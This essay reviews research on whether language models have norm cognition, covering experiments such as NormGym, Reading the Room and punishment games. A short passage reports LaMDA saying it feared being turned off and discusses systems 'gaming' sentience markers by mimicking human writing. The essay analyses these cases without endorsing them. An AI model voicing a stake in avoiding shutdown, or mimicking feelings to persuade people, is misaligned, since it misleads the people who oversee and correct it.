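The punitive predictions fit the script of protest and blame. People have more reason to tell stories about confrontations than about times when everyone kept quiet. Rai and colleagues suggest that training text may contain too much moral outrage and too little everyday restraint. However, they tested only post-trained models, so they could not tell which stage of training made the models punitive.

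### Rewarding principled answers

In post-training, developers reward some answers over others. Rai and colleagues suggest that this may favour answers that make a clear judgment, and that safety policies may push models to condemn wrongdoing openly. If so, a model could learn to sound principled because such answers earned higher scores. In the example above, this would make a model without norm cognition more likely to protest, and bring the ratio still closer to 1.

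The effect could also be the opposite if the developer rewarded agreeable answers. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, point out that companies rarely explain their tuning methods well enough for researchers to understand why those methods work.

What a model learns in post-training isn't necessarily pretence. Children also learn which behaviour earns approval, and a rewarded response can become part of how they make decisions. But developers reward a good answer whether the model has a general grasp of the norm or has only learned what a good answer sounds like.

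### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described a similar difficulty for tests of sentience, the capacity to feel, in an Aeon magazine essay reproduced in YFile (2023). They begin with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. The model's replies to him had included a statement that it was afraid of being turned off.

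Scientists test for sentience in animals by looking for many markers. Markers of pain include tending a wound, and giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus only when the stimulus is severe enough. Finding such behaviour in an octopus makes it more likely that the octopus feels pain.

Andrews and Birch say that a system is "gaming" the markers when it isn't sentient but uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour that would persuade people it is. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. LaMDA learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including descriptions of feelings that other people found believable, so its moving account of fear should not persuade us. Gaming brings a marker's likelihood ratio close to one, because a system that feels nothing is about as likely to show the marker as one that feels.

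The problem also arises with facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that senses when trainee doctors press on it and makes a pained expression modelled on a human one. That expression would be good evidence of pain in a person, but in the robot it is evidence only that the designers copied people successfully.

Discussing the tests in public makes the problem of training text worse. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that interrupts a request for advertising copy to plead for recognition of its feelings. They note that their essay will enter the training data, so a future model that made this plea might just be repeating it. Papers about norm cognition raise the same problem, because they describe the behaviour that researchers find convincing.

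Octopuses and crabs have not learned from human writing, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. Andrews and Birch argue that if these animals show many varied markers of sentience, sentience is the best explanation. For AI, they want to look for deeper features of how a system computes, which it could not mimic. But they think current theories of consciousness are based too heavily on humans to identify these features, so they propose comparing species in which sentience evolved independently to find out which features are essential.

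Norm cognition may be easier to test than sentience. A system might imitate pain perfectly without feeling any. But a system that could work out any new rule from others' reactions, apply it in unfamiliar situations and hold others to it would have at least some of the abilities that make up norm cognition. The gaming problem is therefore less serious for claims about what a model can do in new cases than for claims about what it feels or thinks when it protests.

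### Children learn norms from talk too

If learning about norms from human language disqualified language models, it might disqualify children too. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that human norm psychology is largely a product of culture. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2024) divides normative behaviour into compliance, enforcement and commentary (saying what people may, must or must not do).

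According to Heyes, young children follow and enforce norms using general-purpose learning that they share with many animals. They repeat what earns a smile or a hug, and may be unfriendly to someone who does something unfamiliar because unfamiliarity feels unpleasant. They gradually learn to think explicitly about what is allowed or forbidden, mainly from what adults and other children say. Adults often pass on norms without meaning to. For example, Western parents discussing a picture book with their children mention fairness more often when explaining why members of their own group deserve help.

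Other researchers think humans inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms. They point out that norms exist in every society and that children enforce them from an early age. Heyes replies that societies facing similar problems could have developed norms independently, and that an ability that appears early is evidence of specialised inherited mechanisms only if children have had too little opportunity to learn it. Heyes presents the theory as a framework for testing the two views against each other, not as settled.

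If Heyes is right, learning about norms from what people say does not show that a model lacks norm cognition. The argument also affects how we interpret the children's behavior. The ratio of 6 in the example compared norm cognition with mere preference. It would be lower if the alternative were that the child was repeating what adults say at such moments, as Brandl and colleagues' worry about "This is wrong!" implies.

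There is still a large difference in degree. Shah and Varma note that language models train on orders of magnitude more words than children hear. Children also experience the world through several senses. A model's training text may include the daxing study itself, which three-year-olds have not read.

Children and language models also learn normative behaviour in a different order. In Heyes's theory, compliance and enforcement come first, and commentary develops from them. Pretraining exposes a language model to an immense amount of commentary from the start. Questionnaires therefore mainly test the kind of normative behaviour that develops last in children and that models have had the most opportunity to copy.

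### Prediction, memory and generality

Beyond the text confound, some critics argue that language models can't have cognition because they just predict the next token. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) reply that a simple training objective can produce a complex system. By the critics' reasoning, they joke, humans would be "just next-child producers", because evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction. They also point out that post-training adds other objectives.

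They reply similarly to the charge that models only reproduce what they have memorised. Critics, they argue, often give no evidence of how much a model relied on memory and don't explain why memory should be incompatible with cognition, when people also rely on it for tasks that seem to require reasoning. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who appeals to the text confound. The near-even ratio in the example is weak evidence for norm cognition, but it doesn't count against it. To show that a model is only imitating, a critic needs a result that imitation predicts better than norm cognition does.

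Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, warn against two ways of judging models unfairly by human standards. One is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of ability, when something incidental to the test may have caused it. For example, people seemed better than language models at complex grammar, but the people had been given instructions and training that the models had not. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

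The other mistake is to dismiss a successful method because humans use a different one. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A system with a general method for adding would be competent even if no human adds that way, unlike a system that looked up every answer in a table of memorised sums, which would fail on sums that weren't in the table.

For norms, the equivalent of the table would be a list of familiar violations, each paired with a suitable complaint. A more general system could take a new rule, recognise what broke it and tell when an exception applied. Either system might have learned everything it knew from text. The useful distinction is therefore whether a system narrowly imitates passing behaviour or has an ability that extends to new cases, rather than whether it learned from text.

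Testing a model on new cases can distinguish the two hypotheses unless the model imitates human reactions so well that it responds correctly to every new rule anyone devises. Someone could still call this imitation, but both hypotheses would then predict the same behaviour, so no behavioural test could separate them.

### Changing the questions

Mitchell recommends that AI researchers control for rival explanations, vary the test items, and examine a system's errors as well as its score.

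One of Mitchell's own examples uses letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models tested did substantially worse. This suggested that the models had relied on familiar sequences.

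According to Millière and Rathkopf, the original researchers replied that the rearranged alphabet required counting, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. The drop in performance might then reflect poor counting rather than poor reasoning by analogy. An altered test should make the familiar answer wrong without making the task harder in some unrelated way.

For norms, a researcher could reverse a familiar rule, for example by describing a library where every visitor must greet the others aloud and silence is an offence. A model that applied this rule would criticise a silent visitor, while one that relied on what people usually write about libraries would criticise a visitor who greets people.

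But the model might only be condemning whatever the instructions describe as an offence, or whatever is unusual in the story. A control story could say that most visitors greet one another but nobody has to. If the model still criticised the visitor who didn't greet anyone, it would be treating a habit as a rule. Another version could leave the rule unstated, so that the model would have to infer it from the other visitors' reactions.

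Voudouris and colleagues point to image recognition as a reason to test such strategies one by one. Neural networks can be extremely accurate at recognising objects in photographs and yet fail when someone changes an image in ways that people can't see, because the networks relied mostly on textures and other superficial patterns. A language model might similarly recognise violations from words such as "pushed" or "sneaked", so researchers should describe violations in neutral language and innocent actions in suspicious language.

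It also helps to find out why a model got an answer right. Mitchell's group gave models and people puzzles in which they had to work out how one coloured grid became another. When the models, including OpenAI's o3, produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. A model may likewise use the wrong rule when it correctly judges that someone broke a norm. Asking for the rule gives some evidence, but the model's explanation may also come from its training text. A stronger test would change the feature the model named and check whether its judgments changed.

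Errors can show the influence of training text more directly. Mitchell describes a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even though the tasks were otherwise equivalent. A comparable test for norms would use cases where people seldom write down the right response, such as doing nothing. Rai and colleagues found excessive sanctions, which are the kind of error expected from a model that imitates its training text, but they did not measure how often each response occurs in that text.

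The most direct approach would be to train two otherwise similar models, one on ordinary text and one on text without protest, blame or moral instruction. If the second model still objected to broken rules, a script learned from such material could hardly explain its objections. Neither Mitchell nor Voudouris and colleagues report an experiment of this kind.

Filtering norms out of training text would be difficult because stories convey them through details such as a character blushing or lowering their voice, as well as through explicit complaints. Removing all such passages might leave a model unable to understand the test. Suppose filtering cut the chance of protest from 0.9 to 0.2 for an imitator, and from 0.95 to 0.6 for a model with norm cognition. A protest would then be 3 times as likely from the model with norm cognition as from the imitator, up from 1.06 times, so it could be better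 evidence even though both models would protest less often. A failure to protest would be hard to interpret, however, since the model might have norm cognition but lack the words or background knowledge.

Researchers can learn something with fewer resources by studying open models. Shah and Varma note that some developers release versions saved at different points in training, and call for more analysis of what the training text contains. Where the text is public, researchers could search it for the test items and see whether a model begins to pass before or after training on them. They could also compare models before and after post-training to help find the source of the punitive answers. Inventing the rules is another way to keep a norm's content out of the training text, although the text would still show how people usually protest when someone breaks a rule.

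## Experiments that teach AI agents invented rules

If researchers invent a rule, a model can't have read about it beforehand. Presumably nobody has written that customers in a certain café may move only on even-numbered turns. A model may come to follow this rule if it can learn from how others behave and react, but it should break the rule if it just repeats what people write about cafés. Because an imitator is less likely to pass, the likelihood ratio is higher, and a pass is better evidence that the model can learn rules from others.

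An arbitrary norm, called a "silly rule" in the AI literature, is an enforced rule whose content has no practical point. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that every human society has many such rules, for instance about hairstyles, hand gestures and headwear. People treat these rules as important and punish those who break them. An AI agent that joined a workplace would have to learn many of them on the spot. This would take what AI researchers call normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which rules a community enforces and to act on them.

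Two papers from autumn 2026 test language models in this way. They are not fully independent, since Gillian Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek of Johns Hopkins University co-wrote both. Hadfield also worked with Köster.

### NormGym

In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model controls a newcomer in a café, which is represented as a grid. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Simple planning software controls up to nine other agents in the café. All but one of these agents know the local norm and follow it. The remaining agent doesn't know the norm, so it sometimes breaks it where the newcomer can see.

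The researchers invented 50 norms in four families:

- Access (12 norms): where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave by the bottom door.
- Procedure (11 norms): how or when an agent may act. For example, agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16 norms): what shape the queue takes. For example, it may have to zigzag away from the counter.
- Allocation (11 norms): who gets what. For example, agents in orange shirts leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right.

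Nothing physically stops an agent from breaking the norm. If it does, a red cross appears on it for one step and it loses 20 points. The agent earns 10 points for each of the errand's two goals, and loses 0.1 points for each step and 5 points for a collision.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At every step, the model receives a picture of the café and a text list of everyone's positions, then chooses a move and writes its best guess at the norm. The researchers then freeze the last guess and test the model six times. Three tests take place in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in a layout the model has not seen, such as a bank or a library. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm, so a model can't comply by luck. Li and colleagues count a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without violating the norm.

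| | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open-weight models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human performance on each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm, rather than from being unable or unwilling to follow it. Many of the animal studies would have benefited from a similar control. The models did only slightly worse in new layouts, which is good evidence that they had learned something more general than a safe path through the café.

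However, the models were uneven across types of norm. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.7% of the café tests about queues and GPT-5.6 Sol only 20.8%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation (48.5% against 30.3%). Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every café test of a procedure norm. Each figure is rough because it comes from fewer than 50 tests, but the results don't suggest a single ability that works equally well on any rule.

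The human figure is not an average. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people, had each of them try two norms, and reported only the best performance on each norm. The 88% corresponds to success on 22 of the 25 norms, with about four people trying each one. If every person had a 41% chance of success on every norm, the chance that at least one of four people would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.41)⁴ ≈ 0.88.

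People may therefore have done worse on average than Claude Opus 5, or much better. Li and colleagues present the figure only as evidence that people can solve the tasks.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' guesses at the norm improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the newcomer kept breaking norms and receiving red crosses. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after another agent's, and hardly at all after others complied. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not come within six squares of anyone from another group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but dropped this guess only after its own move received a red cross.

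Li and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at learning from other members of the community. However, the prompts in their appendix suggest that this is partly because of how the models received the information. When the newcomer broke the norm, the prompt included a written notice, and a record of the violation stayed in the newcomer's memory. When another agent broke the norm, the only sign was a red cross in the picture at that step. The memory covered the last ten steps and listed the others' positions, but not their sanctions. By the time GPT-5.6 Sol changed its mind, most of the 173 moves were no longer in its memory.

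Most people who played the game reported relying on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally. But people can remember a red cross without notes. A fairer comparison would describe everyone's sanctions to the model in the same words and keep them all in its memory for the same length of time.

The models also inferred rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often ended the learning phase with four or more rules, and 43% of all the rules it stated had no basis in the true norm. In one game, it correctly inferred that the queue had to bend to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas. Similarly, three-year-olds readily see a rule in a stranger's pointless action. Joint success is a poor measure of this error, because an agent that obeys five rules when only one is real can still run its errand without a violation.

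Li and colleagues also tried to train normative competence into a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same families. The base model had no joint successes. The best version, which had practised both choosing permitted moves and judging other agents' moves, succeeded in 7 of the 51 café tests (13.7%). It had also become much better at running errands, which may explain part of the gain.

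A version trained only to judge whether others' moves broke the norm improved at that task from 53.4% to 79.9%, but still had no joint successes. Recognizing violations evidently wasn't enough for it to behave well. It was also at a disadvantage, because the versions that practised moves had first been trained on examples of successful games. After training, none of the versions revised its guesses much when it saw others comply or receive sanctions.

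### A debate with a hidden entry rule

In NormGym, a violator loses points. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) instead uses exclusion from a conversation as the penalty, which is closer to how people often treat someone who doesn't fit in.

Three agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them, both running on GPT-5 Nano, are established members who know a hidden rule about how to write messages. The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gets more answers right when it can read the members' reasoning. If the newcomer's latest message follows the rule, the members share their reasoning with it. If not, they reply only "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part increasingly often.

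The 48 rules include adding a light-bulb emoji, writing exactly three paragraphs, and replacing "and" with the made-up word "drendal". No model's training data will have contained "drendal" in place of "and", but some other rules require a greeting or the opening "Great question!", which chatbots use anyway. A model might follow these rules because it already writes that way, although its training data can't have included the fact that this particular group requires them.

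When the newcomer had only a memory of past discussions to learn from, it mostly failed to follow the rule, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. They then added a "normative module", a second model that rewrites the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the patterns in past conversations.
- Infer + Edit first puts the rule into words and then applies it.
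- Contrastive compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that met with a refusal.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each member believes the rule to be, and whether that member is enforcing it.

Agents followed the rule most often with Direct Edit, 61% of the time on average. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% across the designs, while the two smaller models averaged about 35%.

Rules that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, were the easiest (61%), and rules that required an exact count were much harder (17%). A model may have learned that it has to use the word "true" exactly twice and still miscount, so a low score on counting rules doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to learn them. Telling the model the rule, as Li and colleagues did, would help to distinguish failing to learn a rule from failing to follow it.

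Another result is harder to explain as a failure of execution. With Qwen3 8B as the editor, Direct Edit followed the rule "begin with 'gramblix'" 62% of the time, but "begin with 'zorbax'" less than 2% of the time. An agent that understood that the group requires a certain opening word should follow both rules about equally often.

### Copying quirks

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members quirks, meaning habits that nobody enforced. For example, a group might require a smiley face, while one member also writes everything in lower case. A newcomer that understood which habits mattered would add the smiley face and could ignore the lower case. The researchers call the copying of quirks over-imitation, by analogy with children who copy useless steps.

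Models that followed the rule better also copied the quirks more. In one group that required a lightning-bolt symbol, a Theory of Mind module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Contrastive and Theory of Mind, the two designs that focused most on sanctions, still copied quirks, but less than the others did.

Many models copied quirks more often than they followed the rule, but the scoring made this result more likely, because a message counted as over-imitation if it contained any of the quirks, while there was only one rule to follow. If a newcomer copied each of three quirks 40% of the time, independently of the others, 78% of its messages would contain at least one.

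The instructions to the modules may also have encouraged copying. The Direct Edit prompt includes an instruction to make the message "consistent with the communication patterns observed in the transcripts", and a quirk is one of those patterns. The Theory of Mind module received the members' messages without author labels, which makes it harder to recognise a habit as one member's own. These details can't fully explain the copying, since the other designs copied quirks too.

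Copying a harmless quirk may also be sensible. Suppose that getting into the discussion is worth B, that copying a habit costs c, and that the newcomer thinks there is a probability p that the group requires the habit. Copying it is worthwhile if

p × B > c.

The rate of copying doesn't show what the newcomer believes about the quirk. Adding a star to a message takes almost no effort, so a newcomer should add it even if it thinks the star is probably irrelevant, just as a new employee who isn't sure whether the tie or the polished shoes matter will wear both. The modules' written descriptions are better evidence, because they stated the quirks as requirements.

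### When copying has a cost

Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and the module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or breaking the reasoning into at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied these quirks would have little room left for its answer or for the rule.

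Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of model and module. With Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half. The researchers conclude that the models kept copying even though it hurt their performance, and that what looked like norm learning was indiscriminate imitation.

However, they infer the continued copying from these falls, rather than reporting how often the newcomer wrote sonnets. The falls were largest for the models and modules that had copied most in the earlier experiment, which supports their reading. But the falls could have other causes. A required symbol is harder to notice among long sonnets than in short messages, and a model that is shortening its messages may cut what the rule requires. Some of the quirks, such as reasoning in numbered steps, are also reasonable ways to answer a hard question. Counting the quirks in the newcomer's messages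 with and without the word limit would settle the matter.

Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children. They say children copy unnecessary actions because they take them for norms, but copy less when doing so has a downside. For the second claim, they cite an experiment by Keupp and colleagues in which preschoolers were less likely to copy a useless step if it destroyed something valuable. That experiment does show that children copy selectively, but it is only loosely comparable to the test given to the models. The children could see the damage, while the models had to manage a word limit. The children also didn't have to tell an enforced rule from an unenforced quirk, which is the task the models failed.

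Children might not do well at this task either, since three-year-olds have protested when others departed from a pointless action that nobody had enforced. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to put children in a group with one enforced custom and several harmless quirks, and then make the quirks tedious to copy. It is plausible that children are selective in a way that models are not, but nobody has tested this.

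### Why the results seem to clash

Li and colleagues ran a similar test in NormGym and reached a more favourable conclusion. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody sanctioned, such as pausing after every move or always using the same exit. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and the researchers report that it never mistook the habit for the norm.

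| | NormGym's test | *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 3 4B, with a smaller or mid-sized model editing its messages |
| Who has the unenforced habit | All the other agents | Individual members |
| How the habit relates to the rule | A different kind of behaviour | Often the same kind, such as another symbol or word |
| Sanction | A red cross straight after the move | "No response." to a whole message |
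| Main measure | Joint success and the stated rule | How often messages contain a quirk |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than any that Wynn and colleagues used in their modules, so it may be better at following the rule without copying quirks. But within *Reading the Room*, the models that followed the rule better also copied more quirks. If greater ability helps, it apparently does so only well above the range that Wynn and colleagues tested.

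The choice of norms also favoured GPT-5.6 Sol, because Li and colleagues used only norms that it had already mastered. The test therefore shows that a distracting habit usually doesn't disrupt successful learning. They didn't test norms that the model found difficult, where a conspicuous habit might be its best guess.

The sanctions in NormGym are far more informative, because a cross appears on one agent immediately after one move. If the newcomer walks two squares without pausing and gets no cross, it learns that pausing isn't compulsory. But "No response." applies to a message of up to 200 words, and any feature of it could be at fault. The newcomer can still learn from the times when it leaves out a star and gets an answer, but it has to think to make that comparison. The two designs that attended to sanctions copied less often, which fits this explanation.

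In one respect, though, GPT-5.6 Sol had the harder task, because a habit that everybody shares looks more like a norm than one member's quirk does.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. On the two norms where GPT-5.6 Sol got worse, the rule forbade a particular door. In one of these cases, the model took the others' pauses, which were an unenforced habit, as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way, though it didn't name the pause itself as the norm. Where the added habit was pausing, the model could also have paused with the others and still succeeded, because pausing broke no rule in those games. Li and colleagues don't report how often it did.

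A strong model such as GPT-5.6 Sol could join the debate group. In half of the discussions, the members would name the missing feature when they refused. If the model copied quirks only when the refusals were vague, the information in the refusals would be the main cause. If it rarely copied them in either case, model strength would matter more.

### What an invented rule leaves open

Even when a rule is invented, the instructions may reveal that it exists. In NormGym, the prompt says that a social norm may apply, that violations carry a 20-point penalty, and that the model's goal is to infer the norm. It also explains what the red cross means. The model therefore doesn't have to discover that a norm exists or recognise a sanction unaided.

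*Reading the Room* has one stricter condition, in which the newcomer's own instructions don't mention a norm. They only tell it to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if the other agents avoid discussion. With these instructions and a memory, but no module, the newcomer mostly failed. Three of the four modules revealed that there was a norm by telling the model to look for one or for "normative criteria". The prompt for the Theory of Mind module even says that the norm involves surface features such as symbols and formatting. So the evidence that models can learn invented norms comes largely from cases where they were told to look for one or asked to imitate.

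Once a model knows this, it can treat the task as a puzzle. Human writing contains many puzzles about hidden rules, so the model could have learned a general method for solving them from text, even if the text didn't contain this rule. The ability would still be real. But to find out whether the model treats a norm differently from any other hidden pattern, researchers could run the same game with a different story, in which the red cross means that an agent has stepped on a slippery patch of floor. If the model did equally well, its success would show only a general ability to learn what has bad consequences, which people also use to learn norms.

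An agent may also weigh a sanction against the benefit of breaking a rule without feeling bound by the rule, like someone who parks illegally whenever the fine is lower than the cost of a garage. NormGym can't detect this because breaking the norm never raises an agent's score. The agent loses 20 points for a violation, as much as both goals together are worth, but only 10 for even a 100-step detour. An agent that cared only about points would therefore comply perfectly if it knew the norm.

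*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how intrinsic an individual's motive for complying is by how much its compliance depends on outside rewards. In NormGym, researchers could cut the penalty to one point and make the permitted route 30 steps longer than the forbidden one, so that breaking the norm would save two points. An agent that simply weighed the penalty against the extra steps should then start taking the forbidden route. One that still complied would need another motive, though this might only be that the prompt had told it to comply.

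A sanction provides both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) point out in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their agents learn norms from one another and keep to them without any sanctions. NormGym supplies the evidence and the motive together. To separate them, researchers could exempt the newcomer from penalties but let it see everybody else's, so that it has the evidence without the motive.

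Neither experiment tests whether a model enforces the rule on others. The newcomer in NormGym can only move in four directions or wait, so it can't object to a violation. The other agents can't object either, because the software hands out the red crosses automatically. In *Reading the Room*, only the established members can refuse to answer, and the researchers' procedure determines when they do.

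### Agents that have never read anything

Another way to avoid the text confound is to study agents that have never learned from text. Köster and colleagues used small neural networks that start with random settings and learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Their only input is coloured pixels, and they start with no concept of a norm, a violation or a punishment. In groups of eight, they move around a simulated field and eat berries worth four points each. One kind of berry is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, later berries are worth only one point to that agent.

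Each agent can fire a beam at another, which costs the shooter 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- With no rules, firing the beam never pays.
- With an important rule, an agent that eats a poisonous berry changes colour in the eyes of the others. Anyone who hits a marked agent gains 15 points instead of losing 20.
- With an additional silly rule, one kind of harmless berry has the same effect.

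Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after they ate it. They learned to avoid it under the important rule because the punishment came sooner. In the middle stages of training, groups that also had the silly rule did even better, despite the points they wasted on punishing agents for eating something harmless. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had already reported this effect in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*.

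Köster and colleagues explain the silly rule's benefit by the order in which agents learn. Agents have little reason to comply until others have become good at punishing. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever that agent ate, so a second taboo gives agents more practice at punishing, though they must learn to avoid each kind of forbidden berry separately. The researchers also tested agents individually in a room containing only one object. Agents from groups with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and better at avoiding the poison.

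These agents punish as third parties, and the silly rule forbids a harmless act. This rules out revenge, sympathy for a victim and the text confound. No experiment with animals or infants has ruled out all three while testing a harmless custom. But the researchers chose the taboos, marked the violators and rewarded the agents for punishing them. The reward fully explains the punishment, so there is no reason to credit the agents with an ought-thought.

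Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left the content of the norms open. Their agents share a public record of who has punished whom, and in what situation. Each agent has a component that learns from this record to predict whether the group would disapprove of what it sees. The agent then receives an extra reward:

- +α if it punishes and the component predicts disapproval;
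- −β if it punishes and the component predicts approval;
- 0 if it doesn't punish.

In one game, berries of a given colour grow faster the more of them there are, so a group does best if everybody plants the same colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half green. Groups with the extra reward were more likely to settle on one colour, and they punished agents who planted another or ate without planting. Some groups settled on blue, an arbitrary norm that the researchers hadn't chosen and no agent preferred. This happened because early chance patterns in planting and punishing reinforced themselves.

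In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the agents did better with the public record than when each learned only from the sanctions it had witnessed. They made good use of what happened to others, which the language models in NormGym mostly failed to do, but these agents had a component built for this purpose.

Vinitsky and colleagues also built in the motive. They rewarded agents for punishing what their group punishes, and showed that this is enough for a norm to emerge and last. Their experiment is good evidence about how a group could come to have norms, but it can't show that an agent would develop the motive by itself.

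Li and colleagues also trained agents of this kind, without such a component, in NormGym. Each had a million steps to learn a single norm, but the two versions had joint success rates of only 8.0% and 12.7% in the café. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the agents completed nearly all of their errands but usually broke the norm. With the penalties, they spent more than half of their steps waiting and never moved at all in about a fifth of the tests, since standing still reliably avoids penalties without requiring an agent to learn the norm.

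## How AI agents respond when others break rules

NormGym and *Reading the Room* tested whether language models learn rules, but not whether the models hold others to those rules. Other researchers have let models punish, report or criticise one another.

### Paying to punish a selfish player

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) repeated Jordan and colleagues' (2016) human experiment on third-party punishment, using agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers programmed one player to keep all of its $10 rather than share it with another player. An agent watching them could spend $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. A new agent then decided how much money to entrust to the watcher.

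At first, every watcher punished. People vary much more, so Cross and colleagues gave each agent a persona with a demographic background and personality traits. They also had the agents think about what kind of person they were dealing with. Without this step, the new agents trusted punishers no more than non-punishers. With both additions, 64.8% of watchers punished when they knew the new agent would hear about it, and 48.9% did when told their decision would stay private.

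Cross and colleagues attribute the gap of 16 percentage points to concern for reputation, and the punishment that remained in private to an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness. They offer these figures as predictions that still need testing on people. The figures are hard to interpret as evidence about the agents, because each agent had to describe its approach to "trust and fairness in economic decisions vs maximizing your own payoff" in the persona step. An agent that has just described itself as fair-minded will probably act accordingly. The first player was also selfish every time, so agents that would punish anyone could have produced the same unanimous punishment.

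*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) included fair players for comparison. Its 4,068 agents, which ran on four models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, watched one player divide 30 points with another. Each agent had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to wipe out the divider's earnings. The researchers gave 1,017 people the same task.

The models punished more often than the people did. They generally accepted an equal split, but punished much more often once the split was 16 to 14. Their rate of punishment then stayed about the same for more unequal splits, whereas people punished more as the split became more unequal.

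### Enforcement or recall

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, argue that repeating a human experiment with AI agents is a kind of translation, partly because the experimenter can't remove what a model has learned from its training text. For these games, that probably includes the published results. Economists have often reported that people pay to punish unfairness, and psychologists that people behave better when watched. A model that had learned both findings would produce much of the behavior Cross and colleagues observed.

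People never punish unanimously in these games, so the agents did not just reproduce the human data. But a model might well punish every time if it had learned the general lesson of the experiments rather than the percentages of people who punished. Deck and colleagues found similar uniformity when they had groups of agents choose a principle for distributing income without knowing which income they would get. The agents favoured the same principle as human groups, but agreed on it much more often.

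When Liu and colleagues asked agents to rate their emotions before deciding, most of the models punished more. The researchers conclude that the link between emotion and punishment was not merely inherited from training text. This doesn't follow, because in human writing, people who have just expressed anger are more likely to retaliate. A model that continues text in familiar ways should therefore also punish more after writing down a negative rating.

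A better test would make the familiar answer wrong. For example, the player who divides 30 points in an invented community might have to keep 20, and the agent might learn this only by seeing others fined for keeping fewer. An agent enforcing this rule would punish a player who split the points equally, whereas one recalling the economic games would punish a player who kept 20.

### What a cost could be for an agent

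A test of costly punishment depends on the punisher valuing what it gives up. Liu and colleagues paid their human participants 0.01 yuan per point, so even the most expensive punishment cost a person only 0.09 yuan, or about one US cent. People still punished less as the price rose. The models generally responded less to price than people did, although o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, responded more than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, punished more when punishment was more expensive.

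The researchers suggest that models enforce fairness so rigidly partly because they have no "real stakes". The points existed only as numbers in a prompt, and nothing happened to the model when it lost them. There are several ways in which losing points could matter more:

- The agent's instructions could tell it to earn as many points as possible. Spending them on punishment would then make it worse at its task, although the goal would still be the experimenter's.
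- The points could pay for something the agent uses later, such as extra steps, memory or access to a tool. An agent that spent them would be able to do less.
- The points could serve as rewards in training, as in Köster and colleagues' berry game, so that losing them would make an action less likely in future. A language model would face a cost of this kind if its developers trained it on the game.

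A test of punishment needs evidence that the agent acts to keep its points when nobody has broken a rule. The test doesn't have to establish whether the agent can feel a loss.

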